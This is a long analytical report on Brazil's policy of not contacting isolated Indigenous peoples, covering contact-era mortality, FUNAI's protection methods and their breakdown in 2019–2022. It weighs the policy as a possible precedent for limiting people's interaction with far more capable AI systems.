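# Brazil's policy of non-contact with isolated peoples as a precedent for limiting human interaction with far more capable AI

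## Brazil's policy and the question it raises about AI

Brazil's non-contact policy covers Indigenous peoples who live without sustained relations with the society around them. Since 1987, the rule at FUNAI, the federal agency for Indigenous affairs, has been to protect these peoples' land and not to initiate contact unless a group is in danger. FUNAI, founded in 1967 and now called the National Foundation of Indigenous Peoples, spent its first twenty years sending expeditions to find such peoples, as an older government service had done. Disease then killed large shares of the groups the expeditions reached.

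The policy is a possible precedent for limiting human interaction with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Developers may eventually have systems far more capable than the people who use them, and nobody knows how prolonged interaction with such systems would affect a person. Brazilian officials concluded that the mere presence of their powerful society harmed isolated peoples, and chose to keep away from groups they could have reached. Whether this supports keeping some distance between people and far more capable AI depends on why the officials changed course and how much of their reasoning applies to a subject as different as AI.

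### Who the isolated peoples are

An isolated people is an Indigenous group with no sustained relations with the surrounding society, often by choice after earlier violence or disease. The FUNAI official Amorim writes in *Povos indígenas isolados no Brasil e a política indigenista* that the agency applies the term to groups that have no permanent relations with the national society, or that rarely interact with non-Indigenous people and other Indigenous peoples. The United Nations human rights office says such groups tend to avoid all outsiders. Indigenous organisations in Colombia dispute the word "isolated" because they hold that isolation does not exist, and Bond (2025), in *A new book brings data on free peoples of the Amazon*, gives "free peoples" as another name.

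The circumstances of isolated peoples vary widely. Amorim describes both a man who is the only survivor of his people's massacre and sizeable societies that occasionally deal with their neighbours through war, raids or signs left deliberately. All are contemporary societies whose histories involve outsiders. Sydney Possuelo, the FUNAI field specialist (*sertanista*) who did most to change the policy, said in a 1999 interview that no isolated group in Brazil was unaware of the society around it. He thought every group had at some point met or clashed with the advancing frontier.

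*Entrevista com Sidney Possuelo* (Costa, 2017) introduced that interview to new readers. The interview also includes a disagreement about what counts as contact. Márcio Santilli, a former president of FUNAI, argued that some "isolated" groups were already in contact with ranchers, missionaries or drug traffickers, and that the label meant only that the Brazilian state had not made the relationship official. Possuelo disagreed, saying that people who are attacked, shoot arrows and run have had a confrontation, not contact. His usage reserves "contact" for the start of sustained face-to-face relations, which usefully separates events with very different consequences. Under this definition, when a group of Awá-Guajá came to a Guajajara village in Maranhão in November 2026, accepted food and went back into the forest, they made an approach rather than contact.

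Glenn Shepard, an anthropologist at the Museu Paraense Emílio Goeldi, told Oliveira (2026), in *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*, that the rubber boom of 1895 to 1912 drove some of these peoples into hiding. Rubber barons enslaved Amazonian peoples to work the estates and killed a great many, and some groups fled and have avoided all other peoples since. The slavery continued after the boom. In *Uncontacted tribes*, Possuelo recalls a 1971 mission to bring out Jaboti and Makurap people whom rubber estates still held. On the way, his Indigenous companions refused to go further after finding huts, the remains of fires and sharpened bamboo stakes that a people who wanted no visitors had hidden under leaves as defences.

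Later groups fled for other reasons, mainly cattle ranching. The man who outlived his people lived in Rondônia, and *Povos Indígenas Isolados e de Recente Contato no Brasil* (Vaz, 2013) traces the killing of his relatives to a massacre that began in 1985 under pressure from ranch owners. In Maranhão, ranchers attacked the family group of Karapiru, an Awá-Guajá man. He escaped and lived in the hills for ten years, part of that time with a younger companion, before coming down in Bahia, more than 2,000 kilometres from home. Possuelo, who went to fetch him, found that a son of Karapiru's whom the ranchers had caught on a wire fence was by then working for FUNAI. Violence does not explain every case, and Amorim allows for groups that chose to withdraw so that they could control whom they dealt with and be less vulnerable.

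FUNAI has 115 records of isolated peoples, Oliveira reported on 5 December 2026. The state has confirmed 29 of them and is still studying the other 86. The total number of people is unknown. A record is a report of a group's presence, and confirming one can take years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015). In May 2016 the agency had 103 records and 26 confirmations, so the confirmed total rose by three in ten years. A figure of 119 also circulates, but it is not reliable enough to use because Bond gives it for Brazil, while Oliveira gives it for the whole of the Amazon and the Gran Chaco, the dry plain that Brazil shares with Argentina, Bolivia and Paraguay.

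### From attraction to non-contact

Until the end of the monarchy in 1889, missionaries handled nearly all of Brazil's dealings with Indigenous peoples. The republic wanted a secular programme and in 1910 created the Indian Protection Service, or SPI. Its head, the army officer Cândido Rondon, ordered his men to die if necessary but never to kill. Possuelo told Mongabay, an environmental news service, in 2023 that he had made the order the motto of his own expeditions.

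The SPI's doctrine was integration. In Scientific American's *Prime Directive for the Last Americans*, Possuelo summed up the idea as the belief that civilisation belonged to all mankind, so the state should bring it to those who lacked it. The method was called "attraction and pacification". A team set up a post near a group's territory, left metal tools where the group would find them, and waited. Possuelo's own team put knives, axes and pots in a shelter at the edge of the forest and added more only when the group had left something too, such as honey or a piece of game. Once the group left a machete carved out of bamboo, which he took as a request for a steel one.

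Economic interests also influenced Indigenous policy from early on. Bigio, in *A ação indigenista brasileira sob a influência militar e da Nova República*, argues that republican governments shaped the policy so that it would not hinder development. In *Q&A With Iconoclast Who Makes First Contact With Amazonian Tribes* (Angelo, 2007), Possuelo says that after Rondon left, owners of rubber forests would call in the SPI to remove people from land the owners regarded as theirs, and that the service even sold land with its inhabitants still on it. The military government closed the SPI in 1967, after 57 years. Historians mostly link its end to the abuses and crimes of its officials. Valente (2019), in *Agonia e extinção do Serviço de Proteção aos Índios no regime militar*, agrees but also looks for the political forces behind the closure.

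FUNAI inherited the method and soon used it for road building. In the 1970s the military governments built roads through the Amazon, and sertanistas went ahead to contact whoever lived on the route. FUNAI reached the Panará in 1973 so that work on the BR-163 highway could continue. The builders of another road, the BR-174, forced contact on the Waimiri Atroari. Both peoples lost most of their population, according to *Isolated groups*, published by Indigenous Peoples in Brazil.

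Opposition had grown outside FUNAI before the agency changed course. In October 1986 the Indigenist Missionary Council and Anchieta Operation brought together 23 participants, including anthropologists, lawyers, missionaries and representatives of the Union of Indigenous Nations. In a communiqué, the participants attacked a FUNAI plan to "attract the last isolated indigenous groups", which they suspected was meant to clear the way for further government projects. In June 1987 Possuelo organised the first national meeting of sertanistas, sponsored by FUNAI, where the men who had made the contacts reviewed what had happened to the people they contacted.

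They concluded that contact was harmful in itself. According to the Pulitzer Center, they recommended legally recognizing the land of isolated groups, keeping out loggers, miners and settlers, and making no contact unless a group faced extinction. If contact proved unavoidable, health was to come first. Indigenous Peoples in Brazil gives a looser version of the exception, under which FUNAI would contact groups that were "at risk". The two thresholds are far apart, and most cases where such a rule matters fall between them, since almost any isolated group with loggers nearby is at risk of something.

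FUNAI turned the recommendations into ordinances. Two, dated 6 July 1987, set up a dedicated unit and gave it guidelines; a third, dated 29 August 1988, regulated the protection system. This may be why Vaz, who worked in the unit for years, dates the policy to 1988 and most other writers date it to 1987. Possuelo became the unit's head. Its field teams, which had existed to draw isolated people out of the forest, now had to keep others from going in. Aparicio, Girardi and colleagues (2026), in *Povos indígenas isolados ante as políticas da extrema direita brasileira no governo*, call the result a paradigm of "protection, autonomy and non-contact", which Brazil followed until the government of 2019 to 2022 broke with it.

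### Why Possuelo changed his mind

Possuelo had made contact with seven groups himself, and he keeps returning to the case of the Arara of Pará. The Trans-Amazonian Highway had cut through their land, and a FUNAI team had been following them for nine years when, at the end of 1979, the Arara wounded three of its members with arrows. FUNAI then sent Possuelo, who stopped the pursuit and asked for the removal of the settlers who had come in with the road. He also requested medical staff and a helicopter, because he knew that viruses had killed more Indigenous people than anything else. The Arara attacked his post after four months. He put out more gifts, and after nine months they came to the post peacefully.

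Some of them then went back to their longhouse in the forest, and others stayed at the post. Soon a few of those at the post were coughing. The team gave them antibiotics at once but could not treat the others. Search parties found several of those who had left dead, including a woman whose small daughter was lying on her and trying to nurse.

"With all the paraphernalia I had brought there, we still weren't successful", he told Mongabay. Of everything he has said on the subject, this is the most relevant to a later decision about AI. The Arara expedition had the equipment that critics of earlier expeditions would have asked for, and its leader had expected the danger and correctly identified it. The expedition failed because people carried the harm with them when they walked out of sight of those watching for it.

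He has also told the story in other ways. In 2007 he told Angelo that he had no sudden conversion but changed his mind slowly as he saw what happened to people after contact. Within a year, he said, those who had fought him with bows were thin and begging by the roadside. The two accounts are reasonably consistent if the Arara deaths moved him from doubt to a proposal. He also challenged Angelo to name one people in 500 years who had become better off after contact. He has long experience but also a cause to defend, so his implied claim that none had needs checking against the records of particular groups.

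He seemed to contradict himself about money. In 1999 he said that marking out land without contact cost much more than the old way, because nobody could ask the inhabitants where their territory ended. In one part of Rondônia the expeditions took seven years. By 2007 he was saying that non-contact was much cheaper. He may have been counting different costs. The earlier claim covers only the survey, while the later one, at least as Scientific American reports it, compares guarding a border with providing for a dependent population indefinitely.

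Possuelo's colleagues were not easily persuaded. One complained at a meeting that the change would take away the glory of their work, and Possuelo replied that a sertanista should find his glory in defending "a people he will never see". As late as 1999, he was annoyed to read that a man in Cuiabá was announcing his own contact expedition.

The case for non-contact has always rested on these peoples' wishes as well as the danger of disease. Vaz describes the policy as following from their right to determine their own lives, and Amorim says that it treats their isolation as the fullest expression of their will. On that view, even a perfect vaccine would not justify contact, because the people concerned would still have refused contact. FUNAI still holds this position, and told Oliveira that it protects the conditions for a group to remain isolated if the group decides to. Critics in Brazil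 have answered that the policy only postpones an integration that will come anyway. Santilli told Scientific American, "Of course, you're buying time", but said that buying time was central to softening the effects of contact.

### The question about AI

The AI case also depends on time. Developers now have stronger models than those they release, and their own staff work with these models first. This report concerns still more capable systems, which would clearly exceed human experts across most intellectual work, including influencing people. Nobody yet knows what months or years of conversation with such a system would do to someone's beliefs, judgement or attachments. Some interaction is unavoidable, since nobody can assess a system without using it, and some may bring benefits that no safer route offers. The rest is unnecessary. Does Brazil's experience support limiting it until somebody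 has assessed the effects?

The comparison puts people in general in the position of the isolated peoples, and AI systems in the position of the outsiders. Isolated peoples are as capable as anyone else, but they lacked immunity to the outsiders' diseases and had no way of knowing what would follow the gifts of axes and pots. Possuelo's essay makes the second point in a paternal tone, saying that the newly contacted see a bazaar full of shining things, believe it will solve everything for them, and cannot judge what lies behind it. People who use a highly capable AI may be no better able to judge what will follow. But most of the groups FUNAI leaves alone have made it clear that they want no visitors, whereas many people want to use AI, so a rule that respects the wishes of those groups might override the wishes of AI users.

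It is easy to find many such likenesses and differences, so it helps to have a way of sorting them. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, gave one in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), using the example of billiard balls as a model for gas molecules. Both move and collide, and she called such known likenesses the positive analogy. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as the fact that billiard balls have colours and molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the balls that nobody has yet shown molecules to have or lack. For Hesse, the neutral analogy makes a model worth having because investigators can use it to decide what to look for next.

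She added that likeness alone is not enough to carry an argument from one case to another. The shared features must be causally connected to the outcome in the first case, and the known differences must not include the features that caused it. If infection caused all the harm that contact did in Brazil, the precedent is of little use for AI, since a conversation transmits no virus. But if some of the harm came from dependence on goods that people could not make for themselves, or from a loss of confidence in their own ways of living, as Possuelo believed, similar harm could happen to somebody who talks to a machine every day. Whether it does is not yet known, so this likeness is part of the neutral analogy for now.

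Writers have sometimes called the arrival of AI a "first contact", but no published work appears to connect Brazil's policy to the question of how much people should interact with AI. The anthropologists, doctors and officials who wrote about isolated peoples did not have AI in mind. Every step from their findings to a conclusion about AI is therefore a new inference and deserves more suspicion than the findings themselves.

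The report first covers the evidence on Brazil, beginning with the deaths after contact, because the case for the rule depends on them. It then describes how FUNAI carries out the rule, the years in which the rule broke down, the contacts that happened despite it, and the dispute over whether planned contact with doctors on hand would save more lives than leaving people alone. The AI evidence starts with controlled experiments on how conversation with these systems affects people, followed by the messier reports from public use and the limits that developers and governments have already set. Hesse's sorting can begin in earnest only once both bodies of evidence are in place, and drafting a rule makes sense only after that.

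## How many people died after contact

Nobody in Brazil kept systematic records of deaths after contact, as health workers who took part in several contacts point out in the 2020 article *Better alone than in bad company*. The evidence is scattered through ethnographies, official reports and survivors' memories. For *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) searched ethnographic sources and a Brazilian online encyclopedia of Indigenous peoples for any mention of epidemics, disease or contact. A typical result was a remark that 32 of 180 people had died of measles in 1965. The researchers converted each such remark into a mortality rate, the share of the population that died per year.

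The search found 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people. The median epidemic killed 18% of the population and the mean was 25%, with a range from 0.2% to 97%. Measles made up 37% of the diseases named, influenza 25% and malaria 13%. Influenza killed about as large a share of people as measles did.

### Why everyone fell ill at once

Measles can persist in a population only if there are always new people to infect. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles records from 19 towns in England and Wales and found that the disease was always present only in cities of more than about 250,000 people. In small places it infected nearly everyone, died out, and returned only when somebody brought it back. Walker and colleagues think the same happened in Amazonian villages. Outbreaks could be so far apart that the survivors of one had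 died of old age before the next, which left nobody immune.

Where measles is common, most people catch it as children, so the adults who nurse them are already immune. A small population without that childhood exposure has no immune adults to nurse the sick. In January 1911, for example, a steamer brought measles to Rotuma, a Pacific island of 1,973 people, while the medical officer was on leave. During the epidemic, 489 people died, 326 of them from measles. According to *A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913), deaths were most common among young children and adults of 20 to 25, while people over 45 mostly escaped. The island's late chief had remembered measles passing through when he was a boy, so the older islanders had presumably had it then.

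Some researchers suspect that low genetic diversity may also have made Amazonian peoples more vulnerable, though several studies found that Indigenous people produce antibodies normally. Lack of exposure is easier to demonstrate. When researchers tested Panará survivors in 1980, none had antibodies to the influenza strains that had circulated up to 1967, the year FUNAI's team began looking for the Panará. More than half had antibodies to later strains.

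Hunger and neglect then killed people who might have survived the infection. A few months after contact with one group of Arara in 1981, the sertanista Wellington Gomes Figueiredo visited their village and found a boy of about seven and one woman feeding everybody else, who were all lying in their hammocks. Fausto (2020) describes the same collapse on the upper Xingu River during the measles epidemic of 1954. Whole families were sick at once, nobody was left to find food, and those who fled took the disease with them. Of the 654 people who caught measles, 114 died, even with the medical care of the time.

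### How fast the danger fell

Epidemics became less deadly as the years passed after contact. Walker and colleagues fitted this curve to their 117 cases:

m(t) = 0.26 · e^(−0.036t)

Here t is the number of years since first sustained peaceful contact, and m is the share of the population that an epidemic kills in a year. The curve gives 26% at contact (t = 0), 18% after 10 years, when the exponential term has fallen to about 0.70, and 4% after 50 years. The rate halves roughly every 19 years.

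These rates cover only years in which someone recorded an epidemic. Outbreaks within a society came about seven years apart on average, and the gaps grew over time, so compounding the rates year by year would wrongly imply that a people lost a quarter of its members one year and nearly a quarter of the survivors the next.

The curve also fits the data poorly, with time since contact accounting for only about a fifth of the variation in mortality (R² = 0.19). First epidemics killed anywhere from hardly anyone to most of a village, and the curve does little to predict how many deaths a particular people will suffer. A separate curve for the Kayapó, the only society with enough epidemics to follow on its own, fits better (R² = 0.62, from 11 epidemics). It starts much higher, at 77% mortality, and drops to about 22% after ten years.

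Mortality also depended on the year of contact. In a second model, which allowed for differences between societies, Walker and colleagues estimated that an epidemic at a contact in 1963 would kill 24% of the population. The estimate falls by about 1.6% with each later year, reaching 10% for a contact in 2015.

That 10% is an extrapolation. The most recent first contact in the data took place in 1987. Only four of the epidemics date from after 2000, and two of those were hepatitis. All four struck peoples who had already been in contact for more than a decade, and each killed fewer than 5%. That is encouraging for peoples already in contact but is weak evidence about a first meeting. The health workers' article reports no deaths in contacts in 2014, 2015 and 2019. Walker and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from acquired immunity and how much from better health care.

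### When the carers left

Better evidence on health care comes from Hill's own fieldwork. He reached several groups in Peru and Paraguay within weeks of first contact, and he and his co-authors describe what happened when care continued and when it stopped.

In Paraguay, missionaries and anthropologists treated a band of 25 Northern Ache after contact in 1978. They injected antibiotics when a respiratory infection turned into pneumonia, and they fed the sick. One person died. The following year, a missionary family contacted 35 Ache at Puerto Barra and stayed with them. None of the Ache died from the contact.

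Foreign missionaries also looked after the Yora of Peru well for up to six months. Then they went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. At another Ache community in 1975, many people died after Catholic missionaries who had provided care for a year took a holiday.

These are a handful of cases, reported by researchers who favour planned contact, and the groups that did well were tiny. Still, the interruptions in care are hard to explain away, because the people and the place stayed the same and the most obvious change was the carers' absence. Walker and colleagues conclude that a contact team can bring deaths close to zero if it gives treatment around the clock and supplies food, but that it must be ready to stay for years or even decades. Few of Brazil's expeditions could have promised that. One sertanista recalled that fifty-five people died after five recently contacted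 Xikrin came back from the town of Altamira with flu and infected the others. He had no medicine, and when he went to ask for some, his chief told him there was no money.

The Yanomami lost their health care on a far larger scale, and the government took it away deliberately. Gold miners had brought malaria and influenza into their territory when FUNAI's president expelled the medical teams in 1987. Brazil's National Truth Commission, in *Violações de direitos humanos dos povos indígenas* (2014), found that the area then stayed closed for about a year and a half. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* (da Silva, Nascimento and colleagues, 2021) puts the deaths between 1986 and 1990 at about 1,800, a fifth of the population.

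### Collapse and recovery

Counting deaths in epidemics leaves out people who died between them. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) instead uses censuses of Brazilian peoples. For 24 peoples, there was one count from the time of contact and at least one more from the next 20 years. These populations shrank by 43% on average and were at their smallest 8.6 years after contact.

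Many people had already died before sustained peaceful contact. For 22 peoples, population estimates from an average of 45 years earlier were 5.5 times as large as the populations at contact. A people that shrank by that much would have lost 82% of its members before contact. If it then lost 43% of those remaining, about one person in ten would be left. The one-in-ten figure is this report's own calculation and combines averages from different sets of peoples, so it is only a rough estimate.

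Within ten years of contact, most of the populations were recovering, typically growing by about 4% a year, one of the fastest rates recorded for any human population. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that epidemics had killed mainly the very young and the old, leaving adults who could have children, though some of the growth came from groups joining together. The median population at its lowest point was 108. In the team's simulations, a group of two almost always died out within a century, while groups of more than 500 almost never did.

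They found no sign that peoples contacted later recovered faster, or that living near a town helped, but they warn that an effect of health care would be hard to detect in data like these. A population can also recover in number without regaining much of what it lost, including the knowledge of its old people and, often, its land.

### Disease, violence and loss of land

The Truth Commission objected to explaining all these deaths by a lack of immunity. Lack of immunity did contribute, but this explanation leaves out the decisions that exposed people to infection or made them less able to survive it. The commission attributed at least 8,350 Indigenous deaths between 1946 and 1988 to the state's actions or omissions. It thought the true number was far higher because it had examined only a small share of the peoples affected.

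Disease caused most of the deaths among the Panará. They caught influenza and diarrhoea from the crews building the BR-163 road before FUNAI officially contacted them in February 1973, and FUNAI's own gifts had probably carried influenza too. In Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Panará*, the chief Akè recalls that the survivors were too weak to bury the dead. In January 1975 the air force flew the remaining Panará to the Xingu Indigenous Park, 250 kilometres away, where hunger and living among former enemies contributed to more deaths.

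Figures for Panará deaths differ largely because nobody had counted the population before contact, and the sources start from different estimates. Instituto Socioambiental's *O tempo em que todo mundo morreu* gives a population of 400 to 450 before contact and 79 in 1975. The health workers' article gives a loss of 82.4%, which matches the fall from 450 to 79. The Truth Commission counted 176 deaths, about 66% of the original population, which implies a starting population of only about 267. By 2022 there were 704 Panará.

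The sources disagree about why so many Waimiri Atroari died. FUNAI estimated their number at about 3,000 in 1972, and by 1983 there were 350. The Comissão Nacional da Verdade describes this as a massacre to clear the way for the BR-174 road, a dam and mines. It cites a general's letter about showing visiting Waimiri Atroari the effects of machine-gun fire, grenades and dynamite. It also reports testimony that an aircraft dropped a powder on a village during a festival in 1974, after which pupils from another village listed 33 dead relatives. However, da Silva and colleagues include the Waimiri Atroari in a list of peoples who died of influenza, malaria and other diseases. Both violence and disease may have killed them, and nobody seems to have a reliable way to tell how many died of each.

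Losing land could kill people long after contact. A cattle company set up a ranch on the territory of the Xavante of Marãiwatsédé in 1962, used them as unpaid labour and later sent them to live in a swamp. In August 1966, at the company's request, the SPI helped to move the remaining 263 people to a mission more than 400 kilometres away. Measles was spreading there, and 83 of them died. A table of causes would list these deaths under disease, although the Xavante caught measles because they had been moved off land the company wanted.

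Infection was the largest single danger, and the best-documented one, but how many people it killed depended heavily on what the outsiders did next.

### The peoples nobody counted

All these figures come from peoples with survivors who could describe what had happened. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the societies known in Brazil at the time of colonisation have since died out, and their censuses cover only the rest. Walker and colleagues left out several missionary contacts that killed many people, including those with the Zo'é and the Zuruahã, because they were too poorly documented. Deaths in the forest before official contact are even harder to find. The real losses were therefore probably worse than the published figures.

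The records may also overstate deaths. Ethnographers were less likely to write about a village where everyone coughed for a week and recovered than one where a third of the people died, so the typical epidemic may have killed fewer than 18%. Nobody has comparable counts for peoples who remained isolated, so the death rates after contact cannot by themselves show how many lives isolation saved.

Even records of extinction were sometimes wrong. The Brazilian state listed the Xetá of Paraná as extinct until the end of the 1980s, but several were alive, scattered across other peoples' reserves. Some did not know they had living relatives.

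## How non-contact is carried out, and how it broke down

Leaving an isolated people alone takes constant work, most of it directed at outsiders. The people cannot register their land, report a new logging road or object to a dam, so others have to work out where they live without meeting them, close that area and keep it closed. FUNAI has developed a procedure for this since 1987. The procedure's weaknesses were clearest between 2019 and 2022, when the agency's own leaders neglected or obstructed much of it.

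### From a first report to a confirmed record

The process starts when somebody outside FUNAI reports signs of an unknown group. Staff open a numbered record and tie it to a place, because they may not yet know who the people are or whether anyone is there. Record 76, for example, concerns a group near the Serra da Estrutura in Yanomami territory. Amorim, who coordinated this work at FUNAI, describes three grades of record. A new report counts as "information". It becomes a "reference under study" once staff have gathered and checked enough data to justify an expedition, and "confirmed" only after a trained team has found unmistakable evidence on the ground or from the air.

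The expeditions are exhausting walks through hard-to-reach places. Teams look for camps, paths, leftover food and objects, note the position of each find, and leave. After enough visits, the finds show how a group uses its territory. FUNAI inherited these skills from the old contact expeditions, which used them to reach isolated people.

In 1987 nobody had shown that the traces an isolated people leaves behind were enough to draw a boundary around its land. The first trial took place in Rondônia, in a biological reserve that loggers had overrun. The isolated people there kept retreating, and set hundreds of spikes on the loggers' roads and other intruders' paths. A FUNAI team catalogued the people's traces while policing the reserve with other agencies. In the 1990s this led to the demarcation of the Massaco Indigenous Land, the first for the exclusive use of an isolated people, and to the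 removal of the invaders. The people were still isolated when Amorim wrote in 2016. He takes Massaco as proof that the state can protect a people without contacting them. It was an easier case than some because the area was already a reserve, but FUNAI later used the same method to secure land for other groups.

The method is slow, and builders do not wait for it to be completed. Between 2011 and 2015, FUNAI's unit for isolated peoples advised on at least 23 licensing applications for large projects, including 12 hydroelectric dams. The projects affected areas with 24 records of isolated peoples, seven of them confirmed. Amorim complains that work on dams such as Belo Monte went ahead before FUNAI had the time or money to find out who lived nearby. He wanted the expeditions finished before the state declared a project viable, and the project suspended or redesigned if the findings ruled it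 out.

Until FUNAI confirms a group, the group's protection depends largely on whether it lives somewhere already protected. A survey cited by Oliveira found records in 86 territories, of which 54 were Indigenous lands, 24 were nature reserves of various kinds, and eight had no protection.

### Closing the land and guarding it

The 1987 ordinances set up the unit and its guidelines, but they were internal rules that a later head of FUNAI could replace. Article 231 of the 1988 Constitution, which is stronger law, recognises Indigenous peoples' "original right" to the lands they traditionally occupy. In principle, the right exists before the state draws any boundary, and demarcation only makes it official. In September 2023, the Supreme Court upheld Decree 1,775, the 1996 decree that governs demarcation (Indigenist Missionary Council [Cimi], 2024).

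Funai (2022) describes the stages of demarcation under that decree. Specialists study the area and its history. FUNAI's president approves the proposed limits and publishes them, and anyone affected can object. The justice minister then declares the boundaries, teams mark them on the ground, and the president of Brazil confirms them by decree. Finally, the land is registered as federal property.

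Because an isolated people could die out before this process ends, Article 7 of the decree lets FUNAI control who enters and crosses an area as soon as it establishes that isolated people are there. FUNAI does this through a use-restriction order, which closes the land to outsiders while the studies continue. The orders are temporary and FUNAI has to keep renewing them, so an official can end the protection simply by letting an order expire.

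Field units called protection fronts enforce the closure. An ordinance of 2000 gave them their present form. By 2016 there were 11 fronts with 27 bases, most of them in remote parts of the Amazon. Staff at the bases control access, patrol, join police and environmental agencies on raids, and talk to the people who live around the protected area. The lands with confirmed isolated groups covered more than 26 million hectares, slightly more than the area of the United Kingdom, or roughly a million hectares for each base.

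FUNAI told Oliveira in December 2026 that it also checks satellite images for intrusions, sends expeditions back to look for fresh traces, and runs health barriers, which are checkpoints meant to keep infection out. It draws up contingency plans in case a group approaches a village. It runs no aid projects for isolated peoples.

The policy has included preparation for contact from the beginning. The protection system that followed the 1987 meeting had three branches, one of which dealt with contact when a group's survival was at stake. Jabur (2021) reports in *Una política «a medio camino»* that the sertanistas at that meeting asked for a health plan written in advance, basic facilities, quick dispatch of staff and supplies, and help with food. People had died after earlier contacts because these were missing. In 2018, the health ministry and FUNAI issued Joint Ordinance 4,094 on health care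 for recently contacted peoples. Jabur counts it as an advance but calls the policy for these peoples "halfway", partly because FUNAI had for years given some of them dedicated teams while others, including the Awá and the Yanomami, lost theirs.

Indigenous neighbours do some of the guarding. In Acre, near the Peruvian border, Manxineru villagers built a lookout post and turn strangers away from places where isolated Mashco-Piro people travel. Huni Kuin villagers report traces, sightings and thefts to the government over the internet. Both communities set up health barriers during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Aparicio and colleagues. In Maranhão, Guajajara patrols called the Guardians of the Forest watch the part of their land where isolated Awá live, and several of their members have been murdered.

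The system was short of money and staff well before 2019. Six bases closed between 2012 and 2015. Another, on the upper Envira River in Acre, closed in 2011 after repeated invasions by drug traffickers, and Amorim thinks the closure may have contributed to a contact downstream three years later. In 2013, the coordinators of the fronts warned that field conditions were putting Brazil in breach of Indigenous rights.

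### What happened between 2019 and 2022

Less than a week after winning the 2018 election, Jair Bolsonaro said no Indigenous land would be demarcated if it were up to him. On its first day, his government tried to move demarcation to the agriculture ministry, but Congress refused after Indigenous protests. The government recognised no Indigenous land in its four years. Non-contact remained FUNAI's official policy throughout, and most of the damage that Aparicio and colleagues describe came from appointments, budget decisions and paperwork that officials left undone.

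FUNAI's budget fell by up to 40%, and military men replaced career staff as heads of nearly all its regional offices. In 2019 the agency dismissed Bruno Pereira, who ran the unit for isolated peoples, after he led an operation against illegal gold mining in the Javari Valley. This territory in western Amazonas has more records of isolated groups than any other in Brazil.

The job later went to Ricardo Lopes Dias, who had trained as an anthropologist and spent years evangelising the Matsés people of the same valley for the New Tribes Mission. An association of evangelical lawyers supported him, but public prosecutors, Indigenous organisations and the Brazilian Anthropology Association objected to putting a missionary in charge of keeping missionaries out. In 2019 a member of another mission had already entered the valley illegally to contact an isolated Korubo group, and a court later banned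 him and two others. Lopes Dias lost the post after complaints about poor protection during the pandemic, uncontrolled invasions and renewed missionary activity.

In August 2021 a FUNAI field team confirmed that an isolated group was living at the headwaters of the Mamoriá River in southern Amazonas, outside any Indigenous land. The agency's leaders refused to recognise the group officially, and so avoided the duties that recognition creates, even though they had the team's evidence and the matter had been reported to prosecutors. Work on defining the group's land began only in 2025.

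At Jacareúba-Katawixi, in the same region, the state had recognized since 2012 that isolated people lived there, and had closed the land through a series of use-restriction orders. FUNAI let the protection lapse while land grabbers were moving in from Rondônia. FUNAI's new president, Joênia Wapichana, restored the restrictions in February 2023.

In Ituna-Itatá, in Pará, FUNAI actively put isolated people at risk. It gave confidential reports, including the coordinates of traces these people had left, to the invaders' lawyer and to a senator who wanted the government to lift the restrictions there. FUNAI has to record where a hidden group lives in order to protect it, but an enemy can use the same record to find the group. FUNAI's former president was under criminal investigation over the affair when Aparicio and colleagues wrote.

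Three FUNAI agents who had worked with isolated peoples died violently between 2019 and 2022. Maxciel Pereira was shot dead in the border town of Tabatinga in 2019. Bruno Pereira was murdered on the Itaquaí River in June 2022, along with the British journalist Dom Phillips, and the federal police linked the two cases. The third agent, Rieli Franciscato, was killed in Rondônia in 2020 by an arrow from an isolated group he was trying to protect. Aparicio and colleagues blame the government for creating the conditions in which criminal networks in the Javari Valley felt free to act. That is plausible for the murders in and around the valley, where invaders had also been shooting at a FUNAI base, but harder to show for Franciscato's death.

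### How strong the evidence is

The best independent check on these accounts is forest loss, which Brazil's space research institute measures by satellite. Aparicio and colleagues found that total clearing in eight areas with isolated peoples rose about fourfold, from 6,433 hectares in 2015–2018 to 26,244 hectares in 2019–2022. In 2023, after the change of government, it was 1,001 hectares.

In their yearly figures, Ituna-Itatá alone accounts for 20,416 hectares of the later total, or 78%. Without it, clearing rose by 81% rather than quadrupling. Clearing had also grown every year from 2015 to 2018, before Bolsonaro took office. It peaked in 2019 and had fallen slightly below its 2018 level by 2022, but in the 40-kilometre belts around the areas it was greatest in 2022.

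Deforestation increased most in percentage terms at Piripkura, in Mato Grosso, the home of two of the last three known Piripkura people. Invaders cleared more than 2,100 hectares there in 2021 alone. The land had been under restriction orders since 2008, so renewing an order did not guarantee that anyone would enforce it.

FUNAI's leaders gave a much more favourable account. In the agency's 2022 book, its president, Marcelo Xavier, a police officer, described more than 300 health barriers and over 1.3 million food parcels that let Indigenous families stay at home during the pandemic. FUNAI also reported spending R$82.5 million on about 1,200 operations to protect some 320 Indigenous areas. It restated the duty to leave isolated peoples free and not contact them. It listed 11 fronts and 29 working bases, two more bases than in 2016, so the network had not shrunk on paper.

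These figures could all be correct and still not answer the criticism. The book does not specify how much of the R$82.5 million went to land with isolated peoples. Health barriers stop new arrivals, but Aparicio and colleagues object that FUNAI did nothing to remove the loggers, miners and land grabbers already inside when it suspended entry permits in March 2020.

Xavier's claim about land is weaker. He says spending on settling the status of Indigenous lands rose by 233%, from R$12.7 million in 2016–2018 to R$42.5 million in 2019–2021. Elsewhere, the same book gives the earlier figure as R$18 million and shows that about three-quarters of the money spent up to June 2020 went on buying a reserve for the Krenyê people and compensating occupants of one territory in Bahia. These measures may have been overdue, but they did not protect any isolated people.

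The critics have a stake in the argument too, since one of Aparicio's co-authors works for an observatory that campaigns for isolated peoples and helped build the monitoring platform behind the forest figures. But Supreme Court justice Edson Fachin reached the same conclusion on the most important point. In November 2022, he found that FUNAI had failed to protect isolated peoples' land from invaders except when a court ordered it to.

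### Isolation as a refusal

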